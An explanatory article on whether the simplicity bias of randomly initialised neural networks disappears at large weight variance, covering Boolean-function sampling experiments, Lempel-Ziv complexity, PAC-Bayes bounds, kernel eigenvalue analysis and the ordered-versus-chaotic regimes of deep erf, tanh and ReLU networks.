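# Does the simplicity bias of random neural networks vanish at large weight variance, and do such networks then generalise worse?

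## What is the bias toward simple functions, and what is it meant to explain?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of an untrained neural network with randomly drawn parameters to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. A group of researchers around the Oxford physicist Ard Louis believes this bias is the main reason trained networks generalise, meaning that they give correct answers on inputs absent from their training data.

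The proposed bias toward simple functions is meant to explain why neural networks generalise well when classical learning theory predicts that they should not. A modern network usually has many more adjustable parameters than training examples, and the theory predicts that such a model will overfit, matching its training examples, noise included, and failing elsewhere. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, start from an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, with random ones. Networks took not much longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the true ones. So the same network that works on new photographs could just as well have learned a function that fails on them.

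### Boolean functions and random networks

The question is easiest to study where one can count every possible function. A Boolean function on $n$ bits assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each string of $n$ zeros and ones. There are $2^n$ strings, so one can write the function as a table of $2^n$ outputs. For two bits the table has four rows. With the inputs in numerical order, AND is 0001 and exclusive-or is 0110. Each row can hold either value, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions, which is 16 for two bits. Louis's group has concentrated on seven bits, where the table has 128 rows and there are $2^{128}$ functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

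A fully connected network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, write the computation of layer $l$ as

$$h^{l}(x) = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{n^{l-1}}}\, W^{l} \phi\big(h^{l-1}(x)\big) + \sigma_b\, b^{l}.$$

Here $n^{l-1}$ is the number of units in the layer below, $W^l$ is a matrix of weights, and $b^l$ is a list of added constants called bias terms, which are unrelated to simplicity bias. Every entry of $W^l$ and $b^l$ starts as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ and the bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ set how large the random weights and bias terms are. Papers often report $\sigma_w$ instead of its square, so a network with $\sigma_w = 8$ has a weight variance of 64.

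Each unit applies an activation function, $\phi$, to its sum. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The functions tanh and erf are both S-shaped curves that level off at −1 and 1, so a large sum saturates them. Sine oscillates. Much of the later dispute depends on which activation function is used.

The last layer outputs a single real number, which is converted to 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Repeating this for all 128 inputs gives a table that defines a Boolean function. Many parameter settings give the same table, and the prior over functions, $P(f)$, is the probability that randomly drawn parameters give the table $f$. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of $2^{-128}$, about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

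### The 2018 sampling experiment

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(f)$ by drawing a network's parameters at random between $10^7$ and $10^{10}$ times and counting how often each function came up. The network had 7 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one output. They also checked that it can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions, so a shortage of complex functions in the sample would not simply mean that the network could not compute them.

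Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws. If all $3 \times 10^{38}$ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be below one in $10^{18}$. When the team ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable parameter. By that formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. Extended to all the functions, the formula implies that $P(f)$ ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, because a sample of $10^{10}$ draws can directly show only about ten of those orders.

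To see which functions were the common ones, the team needed a measure of complexity. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the table, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Their substitute was Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from the method behind zip files. The algorithm reads the table as a string and cuts it into words, each being the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. As *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) explains in plain terms, a highly repetitive string needs only a few dictionary entries and therefore scores low. For a string $x$ of length $N$ the measure is

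$$K(x) = \begin{cases} \log_2 N & \text{if } x \text{ is all zeros or all ones,} \\ \log_2 N \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big[N_w(x) + N_w(\text{reversed } x)\big] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N_w$ is the number of words. With 128 rows $\log_2 N$ is 7, so a constant function scores 7, and a function with a score of 84 needs 12 words on average over the two directions of reading. The table 010101… scores low as well. It has as many ones as zeros, so a measure that looked only at their proportions would rate it as maximally complex, yet all the function does is copy the last input bit.

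The functions with high probability all had low LZ complexity. The frequencies also respected an upper bound,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

in which $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and not on $f$. The bound puts a ceiling on probability, and the ceiling drops by a factor of $2^a$ with every unit of complexity. A simple function may still be rare, but a complex one cannot be common. Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived this bound earlier in 2018 from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions, for maps from inputs to outputs in general. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists RNA and protein structures, finite-state machines and models of financial time series among the other systems in which researchers have found the same pattern.

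The bound gives the form that a bias must take if there is one, but it is too general to establish that a given network has one. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) make this criticism of their own group's earlier argument in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, and they prove that there is a bias in the simplest possible case. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If it has no bias term and its weights are drawn from any distribution that is symmetric about zero in each coordinate, the number of ones in its table is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $2^n - 1$. For seven bits, the all-zero function therefore comes up on average once in 128 draws, whereas a table filled in by coin flips would almost always have near 64 ones. The overall scale of the weights does not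 affect this result, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the sign of the sum unchanged.

Valle Pérez and colleagues write that there is nothing fundamental about the choice of LZ complexity. They found similar plots with other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and the share of inputs at which flipping one bit changes the output. These measures correlate but do not fully agree. In 2018 they also suggested that the network's prior may approximate the "universal" prior of Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which weights hypotheses by Kolmogorov complexity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that every actual predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so every predictor is biased toward simplicity in some sense, and calling this particular prior a proxy for the universal one adds little.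 I think the objection succeeds against the comparison with Solomonoff's prior but does not affect the measurements. It does mean that "simple" has to be relative to a stated measure.

The other obvious objection is that a system with seven-bit inputs is too simple. A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* of a later paper by the same group called a small network on seven Boolean variables "extremely unrealistic". The group answered that such a network can express all $2^{128}$ functions and can easily overfit, which is what needs explaining. There is also some evidence from larger systems. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random parameters for a four-layer convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as measured by how many images lie close to a change of label. This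 test used only 250 draws and an approximate formula for the probabilities, so it is much weaker evidence than the Boolean test.

### From the prior to generalisation

A fact about untrained networks can help explain trained ones only if something connects the two. In the Boolean setting, one picks a target function and gives the network the correct outputs for some of the 128 inputs, the training set. Training adjusts the parameters until the network gets all of these right. The generalisation error is the fraction of the remaining inputs that the network gets wrong. With 64 inputs in the training set, $2^{64}$ functions, about $2 \times 10^{19}$, fit it perfectly, but only a tiny fraction of them come near the target on the other 64.

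The prior-based account says why training ends at one of the good ones. It has three premises:

1. The prior over functions gives simple functions far more probability than complex ones.
2. Among the functions that fit the training set, training arrives at each roughly in proportion to its prior probability.
3. The functions that people want networks to learn from real data are simple.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that training on a set $S$ ends at a function $f$ that fits it is $P(f)/P(S)$, where $P(f)$ is the prior probability of $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. If two functions both fit and one is a hundred million times as probable under the prior, training ends at that one a hundred million times as often. If the target is itself simple, the functions that training reaches most often will tend to be the target or something close to it. *Revisiting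 the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) restates the idea without gradient descent: a simple target has such a large share of the prior that drawing parameters at random would produce a perfect fit after comparatively few trials.

The bias must be strong to explain why neural networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, point out that the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. A mild preference for simple functions would therefore be outweighed by the number of complex ones. Only a prior that falls about as fast as $2^{-K}$ can offset this growth.

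A theorem ties the size of $P(S)$ to the error. It belongs to a family known as PAC-Bayes bounds, and it says that with confidence $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, a learner that obeys the proportionality premise exactly has an expected error $\epsilon$ with

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

If the prior is uniform, each label has an even chance of being right, so $P(S)$ is $2^{-m}$. The right-hand side is then slightly more than $\ln 2$, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is not much more than one half, which is the error of random guessing. A prior that puts more weight on functions that fit the data gives a better guarantee. On 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, sorted into two classes, Valle Pérez and colleagues computed a bound of 13.4% for a convolutional network whose actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR10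 the bound was 48.5% and the error 32.0%. The bounds are loose, but they rise and fall with the errors.

The premises are not equally secure. Sampling directly supports the one about the prior, at least for ReLU networks. The 2018 paper called the proportionality premise informal and said that it needed much further work, although the paper's own comparison of trained networks with Bayesian sampling supported it. For the simplicity of real targets, the paper gave general reasons to expect structure in the world and left open which measure of complexity captures it best. The training runs on Boolean targets agreed qualitatively with the account. The small ReLU network's generalisation error rose with the LZ complexity of the target, and on truly random targets the network did no better than a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data.

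### Why a network without the bias is a test

In the networks that the group studied in 2018, a prior tilted toward simple functions always came together with good generalisation on simple targets, so this evidence cannot show that the prior caused the generalisation. Some other property of the networks, or of gradient descent, might have caused it. The PAC-Bayes theorem does not settle the matter, because it gives only an upper bound on the error. It implies that enough bias of the right kind is sufficient for generalisation, but not that such bias is necessary. Valle Pérez and colleagues knew this and left the claim that small bias implies bad generalisation to future work.

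The prior-based account can be tested on a network that lacks the bias but can still fit its training set. If the prior is uniform and training follows it, the account predicts that the network will in effect pick at random among the functions that fit the training set, and so get about half of the unseen inputs wrong, however simple the target. Poor generalisation would support the account. If the network generalised well, the account would lose support, because something other than the prior would have to be selecting the good functions, and it might be doing the same in ordinary networks. The test needs a simple target, because every learner does poorly on very complex targets, and no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible targets.

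Nobody could run this test on ReLU networks, because their prior was hard to change. Valle Pérez and colleagues had tried Gaussian and uniform distributions of parameters with several variances, and the curve of probability against rank stayed almost the same. Adding layers did not help either, since Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that extra ReLU layers make a very wide network's tables more lopsided on average, which pushes the prior further toward simple functions. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues wrote that the weakness of the 2018 work and related studies is that one typically cannot change the bias by much, which makes it hard to rule out some other property of the network as the cause.

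In 2019, Yang and Salman observed that the sampling experiments covered only ReLU networks and asked whether the bias holds for every architecture. They concluded that it does not, based on the eigenvalues of a kernel that describes very wide random networks. In a deep erf network with large weights, the outputs on different inputs become nearly independent, so after thresholding all tables are about equally likely.

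## How do a kernel's eigenvalues show whether random networks favour simple functions?

For seven input bits, the prior assigns probabilities to $2^{128}$ functions, far too many to estimate one by one. Yang and Salman instead use the eigenvalues of the network's kernel. In a very wide random network, the outputs on different inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the kernel is the table of covariances that completely determines it. The kernel's eigenvalues give the average size of each component of a random function, from the simplest to the most complex.

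### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Seven bits have 128 possible settings, so a function on them is a list of 128 values, and the process is a joint normal distribution over those values with mean zero and a 128 × 128 covariance matrix.

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum with one term per hidden unit, each the unit's activation multiplied by a random weight. The terms are independent and have the same distribution, because every unit draws its weights in the same way. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows, and the outputs on several inputs approach a joint normal distribution. Radford Neal worked this out in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as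 Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by induction. They let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives inputs that are already Gaussian. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let all the widths grow together. They also compared finite Bayesian networks with the matching Gaussian processes and found that the two can agree very closely.

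The induction also gives a recipe for the covariance. With $d$ input bits,

$$\Sigma^1(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d} + \sigma_b^2, \qquad \Sigma^l(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are jointly normal with mean zero and have the variances and covariance that $\Sigma^{l-1}$ assigns to $x$ and $x'$. The formula starts from the similarity of the two inputs, passes it through the activation function and rescales it, once per hidden layer. The kernel of the last layer is the conjugate kernel (CK), which Lee and colleagues call the NNGP kernel. Computing it requires no sampling.

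Yang and Salman write each input bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. All input vectors then have the same length, and the kernel depends only on the overlap $c = x\cdot x'/d$, the share of bits on which two inputs agree minus the share on which they differ, so $K(x,x') = \Phi(c)$. With seven bits, the overlap takes eight values between 1 and −1, so the 128 × 128 kernel matrix contains at most eight different numbers. $\Phi(1)$ is the variance of the output at any single input, and $\Phi(c)/\Phi(1)$ is the correlation between the outputs on two inputs with overlap $c$.

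### Splitting a Boolean function by degree

The kernel says how outputs vary together. To get from there to simplicity, one needs a way of sorting functions into simple and complex parts, and Fourier analysis supplies it. The building blocks are products of input bits, such as $x_2$ or $x_1x_4x_5$. For a set $S$ of bit positions, the product is

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S} x_i,$$

and its degree is the number of bits in $S$. The empty set gives the constant function 1, of degree 0. A product equals −1 exactly when an odd number of the chosen bits are −1, so these functions are also called parities.

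There are $2^d$ sets $S$, as many as there are rows in the table of outputs, and any two different products are uncorrelated over the inputs. It follows, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves, that every function on the cube is a weighted sum of the products in exactly one way:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this to expanding a function on an interval into sines and cosines. Degree corresponds to frequency because a low-degree product depends on few bits and a degree-$d$ product changes sign whenever any single bit flips.

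Three small functions illustrate the expansion, with +1 standing for 0 and −1 for 1 in both inputs and outputs. Exclusive-or of two bits is $x_1x_2$, a single product of degree 2. AND of two bits is $\tfrac12(1 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$, and the majority vote of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses the usual definition of a function's degree, which is the highest degree that appears in its expansion. This distinguishes functions poorly, because about 93% of all functions on seven bits have the maximum degree of 7. The share of a function at each degree is more informative. For a function with values ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so the share at each degree is the sum of the squared coefficients of that degree. The majority function on three bits has three quarters of its share at degree 1 and one quarter at degree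 3. Yang and Salman count a function as simple if low-degree products approximate it well.

### Every product of bits is an eigenfunction

A kernel $K$ acts on a function $g$ by replacing its value at each input $y$ with the mean of $K(y,x)\,g(x)$ over all inputs $x$. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. Yang and Salman state in Theorem 3.2 that, for any fully connected network, every $\chi_S$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with an eigenvalue that depends only on the degree of $\chi_S$.

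The proof is short. Let $z$ be the string whose $i$-th entry is $x_iy_i$, which is +1 where $x$ and $y$ agree and −1 where they differ. The overlap of $x$ and $y$ is the average of the entries of $z$. Since $y_i^2 = 1$, it is also true that $\chi_S(x) = \chi_S(z)\,\chi_S(y)$. Averaging over $x$ is the same as averaging over $z$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[K(y,x)\,\chi_S(x)\big] = \chi_S(y)\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\chi_S(z)\,\Phi\Big(\tfrac{z_1+\dots+z_d}{d}\Big)\Big].$$

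The second factor does not contain $y$, so it is the eigenvalue. Renumbering the bits leaves it unchanged, which is why only the size $k$ of the set matters. To compute it, group the strings $z$ by their number $r$ of −1s:

$$\mu_k = 2^{-d}\sum_{r=0}^{d} C_r\,\Phi\Big(1-\frac{2r}{d}\Big),$$

where $C_r$ is the coefficient of $t^r$ in $(1-t)^k(1+t)^{d-k}$. A kernel on seven bits thus has 128 eigenfunctions but at most eight different eigenvalues, $\mu_0$ to $\mu_7$. Yang and Salman have published code that computes them.

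### From eigenvalues to random functions

The eigenvalues lead directly to a recipe for drawing a random function from the Gaussian process. Draw an independent standard normal number $\omega_S$ for each product and form

$$f(x) = \sum_S \sqrt{\mu_{|S|}}\;\omega_S\,\chi_S(x).$$

This sum has the same distribution as the output of the infinitely wide random network. The expected squared coefficient of a product of degree $k$ is $\mu_k$. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ such products, and together all degrees account for the variance of the output, $\Phi(1) = \sum_k \binom{d}{k}\mu_k$. The part that comes from degree $k$ is the degree-$k$ fractional variance:

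$$\frac{\binom{d}{k}\,\mu_k}{\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{d}{i}\,\mu_i}.$$

If $\mu_0$ is much larger than everything else, a typical draw is a constant plus small disturbances. Thresholding keeps only the sign, which the disturbances rarely change, so the same two tables, all zeros and all ones, come up repeatedly. Such a network has a strong simplicity bias. If the variance is instead concentrated at degree 1, a typical draw is close to a randomly weighted sum of the input bits. These functions are still simple, but there are many of them, so no single table need be common.

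Now suppose that all the eigenvalues equal the same number $\mu$. The covariance between the outputs on $x$ and $y$ is

$$K(x,y) = \mu\sum_S \chi_S(x)\,\chi_S(y) = \mu\prod_{i=1}^{d}(1+x_iy_i).$$

If the two inputs differ in any bit, the factor for that bit is $1-1 = 0$, so the covariance is zero. The outputs on different inputs are then independent normal variables, each positive with probability one half. Thresholding them is the same as filling in the function's table with fair coin flips, so every function has the same prior probability. A flat spectrum therefore means there is no simplicity bias by any measure of complexity, not just degree.

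A network cannot fully reach this state if it has no bias terms and its activation function satisfies $\phi(-u) = -\phi(u)$, as erf, tanh and sine do. Flipping every input bit then flips the sign of the output, so the network can compute only odd functions, those with $f(-x) = -f(x)$, and the even-degree eigenvalues are all zero. If the odd-degree eigenvalues are equal, the outputs are independent except that opposite inputs always get opposite outputs. On seven bits, the 128 inputs form 64 opposite pairs, and the prior is then uniform over the $2^{64}$ odd functions.

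### A worked case on three bits

With three bits and an odd kernel, one can do the whole calculation by hand. Of the eight strings $z$, one has overlap 1, three have overlap 1/3, three have overlap −1/3 and one has overlap −1.

For degree 1 the eigenvalue is the average of $z_1\Phi$. The string with no −1s contributes $\Phi(1)$. Among the three strings with a single −1, $z_1$ is +1 twice and −1 once, so they contribute $\Phi(1/3)$ in total. Because $\Phi$ is odd, the other four strings contribute the same amounts again. For degree 3 one averages $z_1z_2z_3\Phi$ instead. The product is −1 on all three strings with a single −1, so they contribute $-3\,\Phi(1/3)$. Dividing by eight gives

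$$\mu_1 = \frac{\Phi(1)+\Phi(1/3)}{4}, \qquad \mu_3 = \frac{\Phi(1)-3\,\Phi(1/3)}{4}.$$

The ratio $\mu_3/\mu_1 = (1-3r)/(1+r)$ depends only on $r = \Phi(1/3)/\Phi(1)$, the correlation between the outputs on two inputs that differ in one bit. A network without hidden layers computes only weighted sums, so $r = 1/3$ and $\mu_3 = 0$. The spectrum becomes flat when $r$ reaches zero.

For erf the expectation in the recursion has an exact form, which Yang and Salman take from Neal. If both inputs have variance $q$ and their covariance is $k$,

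$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{erf}(u)\,\mathrm{erf}(u')\big] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{k}{q+\tfrac12}.$$

Take $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 0$. The first step of the recursion gives a variance of 4 and, at overlap 1/3, a covariance of $4/3$. Each hidden layer then applies the arcsine and multiplies by 4, so the constant in front is $8/\pi \approx 2.546$. For the first hidden layer,

$$\Phi(1) = 2.546\,\arcsin\frac{4}{4.5} = 2.788, \qquad \Phi(1/3) = 2.546\,\arcsin\frac{1.333}{4.5} = 0.766,$$

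and for the second,

$$\Phi(1) = 2.546\,\arcsin\frac{2.788}{3.288} = 2.577, \qquad \Phi(1/3) = 2.546\,\arcsin\frac{0.766}{3.288} = 0.599.$$

With further layers the variance settles near 2.51, while each layer multiplies the correlation by roughly 0.846.

| Hidden layers | $\Phi(1)$ | $\Phi(1/3)$ | $\Phi(1/3)/\Phi(1)$ | $\mu_3/\mu_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.77 | 0.275 | 0.14 |
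| 2 | 2.58 | 0.60 | 0.232 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 2.51 | 0.0039 | 0.0015 | 0.99 |

With two hidden layers, the average squared coefficient of a degree-1 product is four times that of the degree-3 product. There are three degree-1 products and one degree-3 product, so the fractional variances are 92% for degree 1 and 8% for degree 3. With 32 hidden layers, the two eigenvalues agree to within 1%, and the fractional variances are close to 75% and 25%.

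You can check the last figures by counting. There are 16 odd functions on three bits: six are a single bit or its negation, two are the product of all three bits or its negation, and eight are majority votes with zero or more inputs negated. If all 16 are equally likely, the average share at degree 1 is $(6\times 1 + 2\times 0 + 8\times\tfrac34)/16 = 75\%$.

### The seven-bit experiment

Yang and Salman repeated the 2018 sampling experiment with the same two hidden layers of 40 units, but used inputs in $\{\pm1\}^7$. They drew 10,000 networks for each combination of activation function, weight variance and bias variance. For ReLU, a single function made up more than 10% of the sample. For erf, functions repeated less often as the weight variance grew, and at $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ no function appeared twice.

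They then computed the eigenvalues for the same settings. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_b^2 = 2$, the constant component carries more than 80% of the variance. In the recursion, two exactly opposite inputs have a covariance of zero after the first step, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.73 after two hidden layers. Since even opposite inputs get similar outputs, most of the output must be common to all inputs. The constant component has a standard deviation more than twice that of all the other components combined, so thresholding often leaves a constant table.

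For erf without bias terms, Yang and Salman found that most of the variance lies at degree 1 and that larger weights spread it to higher odd degrees. With 32 layers and $\sigma_w^2 = 4$, they report that all odd-degree eigenvalues are equal, so the thresholded functions are uniformly distributed over the odd functions. They call this a complete lack of simplicity bias, apart from the restriction to odd functions.

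The recursion and the eigenvalue formula give the following fractional variances on seven bits. The erf rows use $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 0$.

| Kernel | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 4–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 hidden layers, $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=2$ | 84% | 13% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| erf, 2 hidden layers | 0 | 77% | 0 | 19% | 4% |
| erf, 32 hidden layers | 0 | 11% | 0 | 55% | 34% |
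| Exactly flat on odd degrees | 0 | 11% | 0 | 55% | 34% |
| Exactly flat on all degrees | 0.8% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 50% |

The two-layer erf kernel is far from flat, with a degree-1 eigenvalue about 20 times its degree-3 eigenvalue. None of the 10,000 sampled functions repeated despite this, so a lack of repeats in a sample of this size is weak evidence for a uniform prior. The 32-layer kernel matches the flat one to the nearest percent, but calling its odd eigenvalues "equal" is a slight overstatement, because $\mu_1$ is still about 5% larger than the others. The kernel also describes infinitely wide networks, and the networks in the main sampling experiment had only two hidden layers, so these results don't show how uniform the prior becomes at 32 layers and a realistic width.

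Valle Pérez and colleagues used inputs of 0 and 1 in 2018, while Yang and Salman used ±1, which might matter. Yang and Salman point out that using 0 and 1 is equivalent to using ±1 with smaller weights and an extra bias term in the first layer, so it would be expected to give more low-degree functions. They reran the experiment on $\{0,1\}^7$ and saw the same pattern, with a strong simplicity bias for ReLU and one for erf that fades as the weights grow and is gone at depth 32. The choice of input values therefore does not explain the difference between the activation functions.

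### How far the bias can fall

A kernel with a flat spectrum has no preference among degrees. One might wonder whether some other network could go further and prefer complex functions. Yang and Salman's Theorem 4.1 rules this out in one sense. For any fully connected network, on any number of bits,

$$\mu_0 \ge \mu_2 \ge \mu_4 \ge \cdots \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_1 \ge \mu_3 \ge \mu_5 \ge \cdots.$$

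They call this a weak spectral simplicity bias. It holds for both the CK and the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes gradient training of all layers of a very wide network whose weights barely move.

The reason lies in the form of $\Phi$. Yang and Salman show that it is always a power series $a_0 + a_1c + a_2c^2 + \cdots$ with no negative coefficients. A single layer turns the correlation of its inputs into such a series, whose coefficients are squares. Stacking layers substitutes one series into another, and this cannot produce a negative coefficient either. It is therefore enough to check the ordering for each power of $c$ separately. On three bits, for example, $c = (z_1+z_2+z_3)/3$, and because $z_i^2 = 1$,

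$$c^3 = \frac{7\,(z_1+z_2+z_3) + 6\,z_1z_2z_3}{27}.$$

The eigenvalues for this power are $\mu_1 = 7/27$ and $\mu_3 = 6/27$. Each power contributes only to eigenvalues whose degree has the same parity, so the theorem has separate chains for even and odd degrees and does not compare one with the other. In the erf networks without bias terms, $\mu_0$ is smaller than $\mu_1$.

The theorem permits a flat spectrum because its inequalities are not strict. In the three-bit case, higher odd powers of $c$ bring the two eigenvalues closer together, and in the limit both equal 1/4. A kernel whose power series has nearly all its weight on high powers therefore has an almost flat spectrum, and many layers of erf with large weights produce such a kernel. The theorem also applies only to single products, not to whole degrees. Seven bits have five times as many products of degree 3 as of degree 1, so the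 fractional variance can rise with degree while the eigenvalues stay level, as it does in the 32-layer erf network.

A very wide fully connected network can therefore at most be neutral between products of higher and lower degree, when both degrees are odd or both are even. Researchers can use such networks to test the prior-based account with the simplicity bias removed, but not with it reversed.

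Yang and Salman prove that with many input dimensions the largest distinct eigenvalues are nearly the same whether the inputs are uniform on the Boolean cube, uniform on a sphere or drawn from a normal distribution. In the limit of high dimension, the degree-$k$ fractional variance becomes $a_k/\Phi(1)$, so the power series directly gives the share of variance at each degree. They preferred the cube because its eigenvalues need only a short sum, whereas those on the sphere require integrals that are hard to compute accurately in high dimension.

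### Degree as a measure of simplicity

Yang and Salman describe degree as a natural but imperfect notion of complexity. The product of all seven bits has the highest possible degree, but it is easy to describe because it depends only on whether the number of −1s is odd. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes more generally that a function concentrated at high degree may be simple from another point of view. Conversely, a weighted vote of seven bits with arbitrary weights lies mostly at degree 1, but its table of outputs can look irregular and score high on LZ complexity.

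When the constant component dominates the spectrum, any reasonable measure of simplicity shows a bias, because a constant function is simple by all of them. When the spectrum is exactly flat, the prior is uniform, so no measure shows a bias. The choice of measure matters most between these extremes, where a kernel might favour low-degree functions without favouring functions with short descriptions to the same extent.

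*Neural Redshift* (2024) compared random networks by three measures: frequency in a Fourier decomposition, order in a polynomial decomposition, and compressibility of the map from inputs to outputs. It broadly agreed with Yang and Salman that the simplicity bias is not universal, and traced the bias to common components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations within a layer). Its plots of networks with two inputs also showed differences between architectures that no single complexity score captures, so two priors can have the same average complexity and still favour different functions.

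## Why do large weights and depth remove the bias for some activations and not for others?

A kernel has a flat spectrum when the outputs on different inputs are uncorrelated. Whether a deep network's outputs become uncorrelated depends on how a single layer changes the correlation between two inputs, because every later layer repeats the operation. Erf, tanh and sine layers with large weights lower the correlation, while a ReLU layer without bias terms raises it, whatever the size of its weights.

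### The correlation map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, follow two inputs through a very wide random network. They first track the variance $q$ of the units' sums for a single input:

$$q^{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^l}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal number. For tanh, the variance settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers. Once both inputs have this variance, a single function turns the correlation $c$ before a layer into the correlation after it:

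$$C(c) = \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big] + \sigma_b^2}{q^*},$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are normal with mean zero, variance $q^*$ and correlation $c$. This function is the correlation map. It is the kernel recursion of the previous section divided by the variance.

Identical inputs stay identical, so $C(1) = 1$ and a correlation of 1 is always a fixed point of the map. What matters is whether nearly identical inputs stay together. Poole and colleagues test this with the slope of the map at 1,

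$$\chi_1 = C'(1) = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

which is also the factor by which one layer stretches a small squared distance between two inputs. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, a correlation of 0.99 moves closer to 1 with every layer, and the network is in the ordered regime. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, the gap widens, and the network is in the chaotic regime.

The power series from the previous section, $C(c) = a_0 + a_1c + a_2c^2 + \cdots$, shows where the correlation ends up after many layers. Its coefficients are never negative, and they add up to 1 because $C(1) = 1$. The slope at 1 is $a_1 + 2a_2 + 3a_3 + \cdots$, which is the average power of $c$, weighted by the coefficients. Because no coefficient is negative, the curve can only bend upward between 0 and 1. If the average power is 1 or less, a curve that does bend stays above the diagonal until it reaches 1, and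 repeated layers bring every pair of inputs to a correlation of 1. If the average power exceeds 1, the curve dips below the diagonal just below 1 and meets it at exactly one lower value, $c^*$. The correlation between any two different inputs then approaches $c^*$ if it starts between 0 and 1.

Bias terms counteract chaos because each unit adds the same constant to its sum for both inputs, which contributes $\sigma_b^2/q^*$ to $a_0$ and raises $c^*$. For tanh with bias terms, Poole and colleagues describe three ranges of $\sigma_w$. All inputs converge when the weights are small, the correlation settles at a $c^*$ between 0 and 1 when they are intermediate, and $c^*$ approaches 0 when they are very large. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer matched the formulas. Correlations typically took about 20 layers to approach their final value.

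Yang and Salman's erf network with $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and no bias terms has the correlation map $C(c) = \arcsin(0.834\,c)/\arcsin(0.834)$. Its slope at $c = 1$ is 1.53, so the gap between two nearly identical inputs grows by about half in each layer. Near $c = 0$ the slope is 0.846, as in the three-bit example, so a small remaining correlation shrinks more slowly, by about 15% per layer.

### Where chaos begins without bias terms

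For an odd activation such as erf, tanh or sine, and with $\sigma_b = 0$, the series contains only odd powers. The average power then exceeds 1 unless the map is exactly $C(c) = c$, so a nonlinear network of this kind is chaotic whenever its variance does not die out. When $q$ is tiny, $\phi(u)$ is close to $\phi'(0)\,u$, and each layer multiplies $q$ by $\sigma_w^2\,\phi'(0)^2$. The transition therefore lies at

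$$\sigma_w^2\,\phi'(0)^2 = 1.$$

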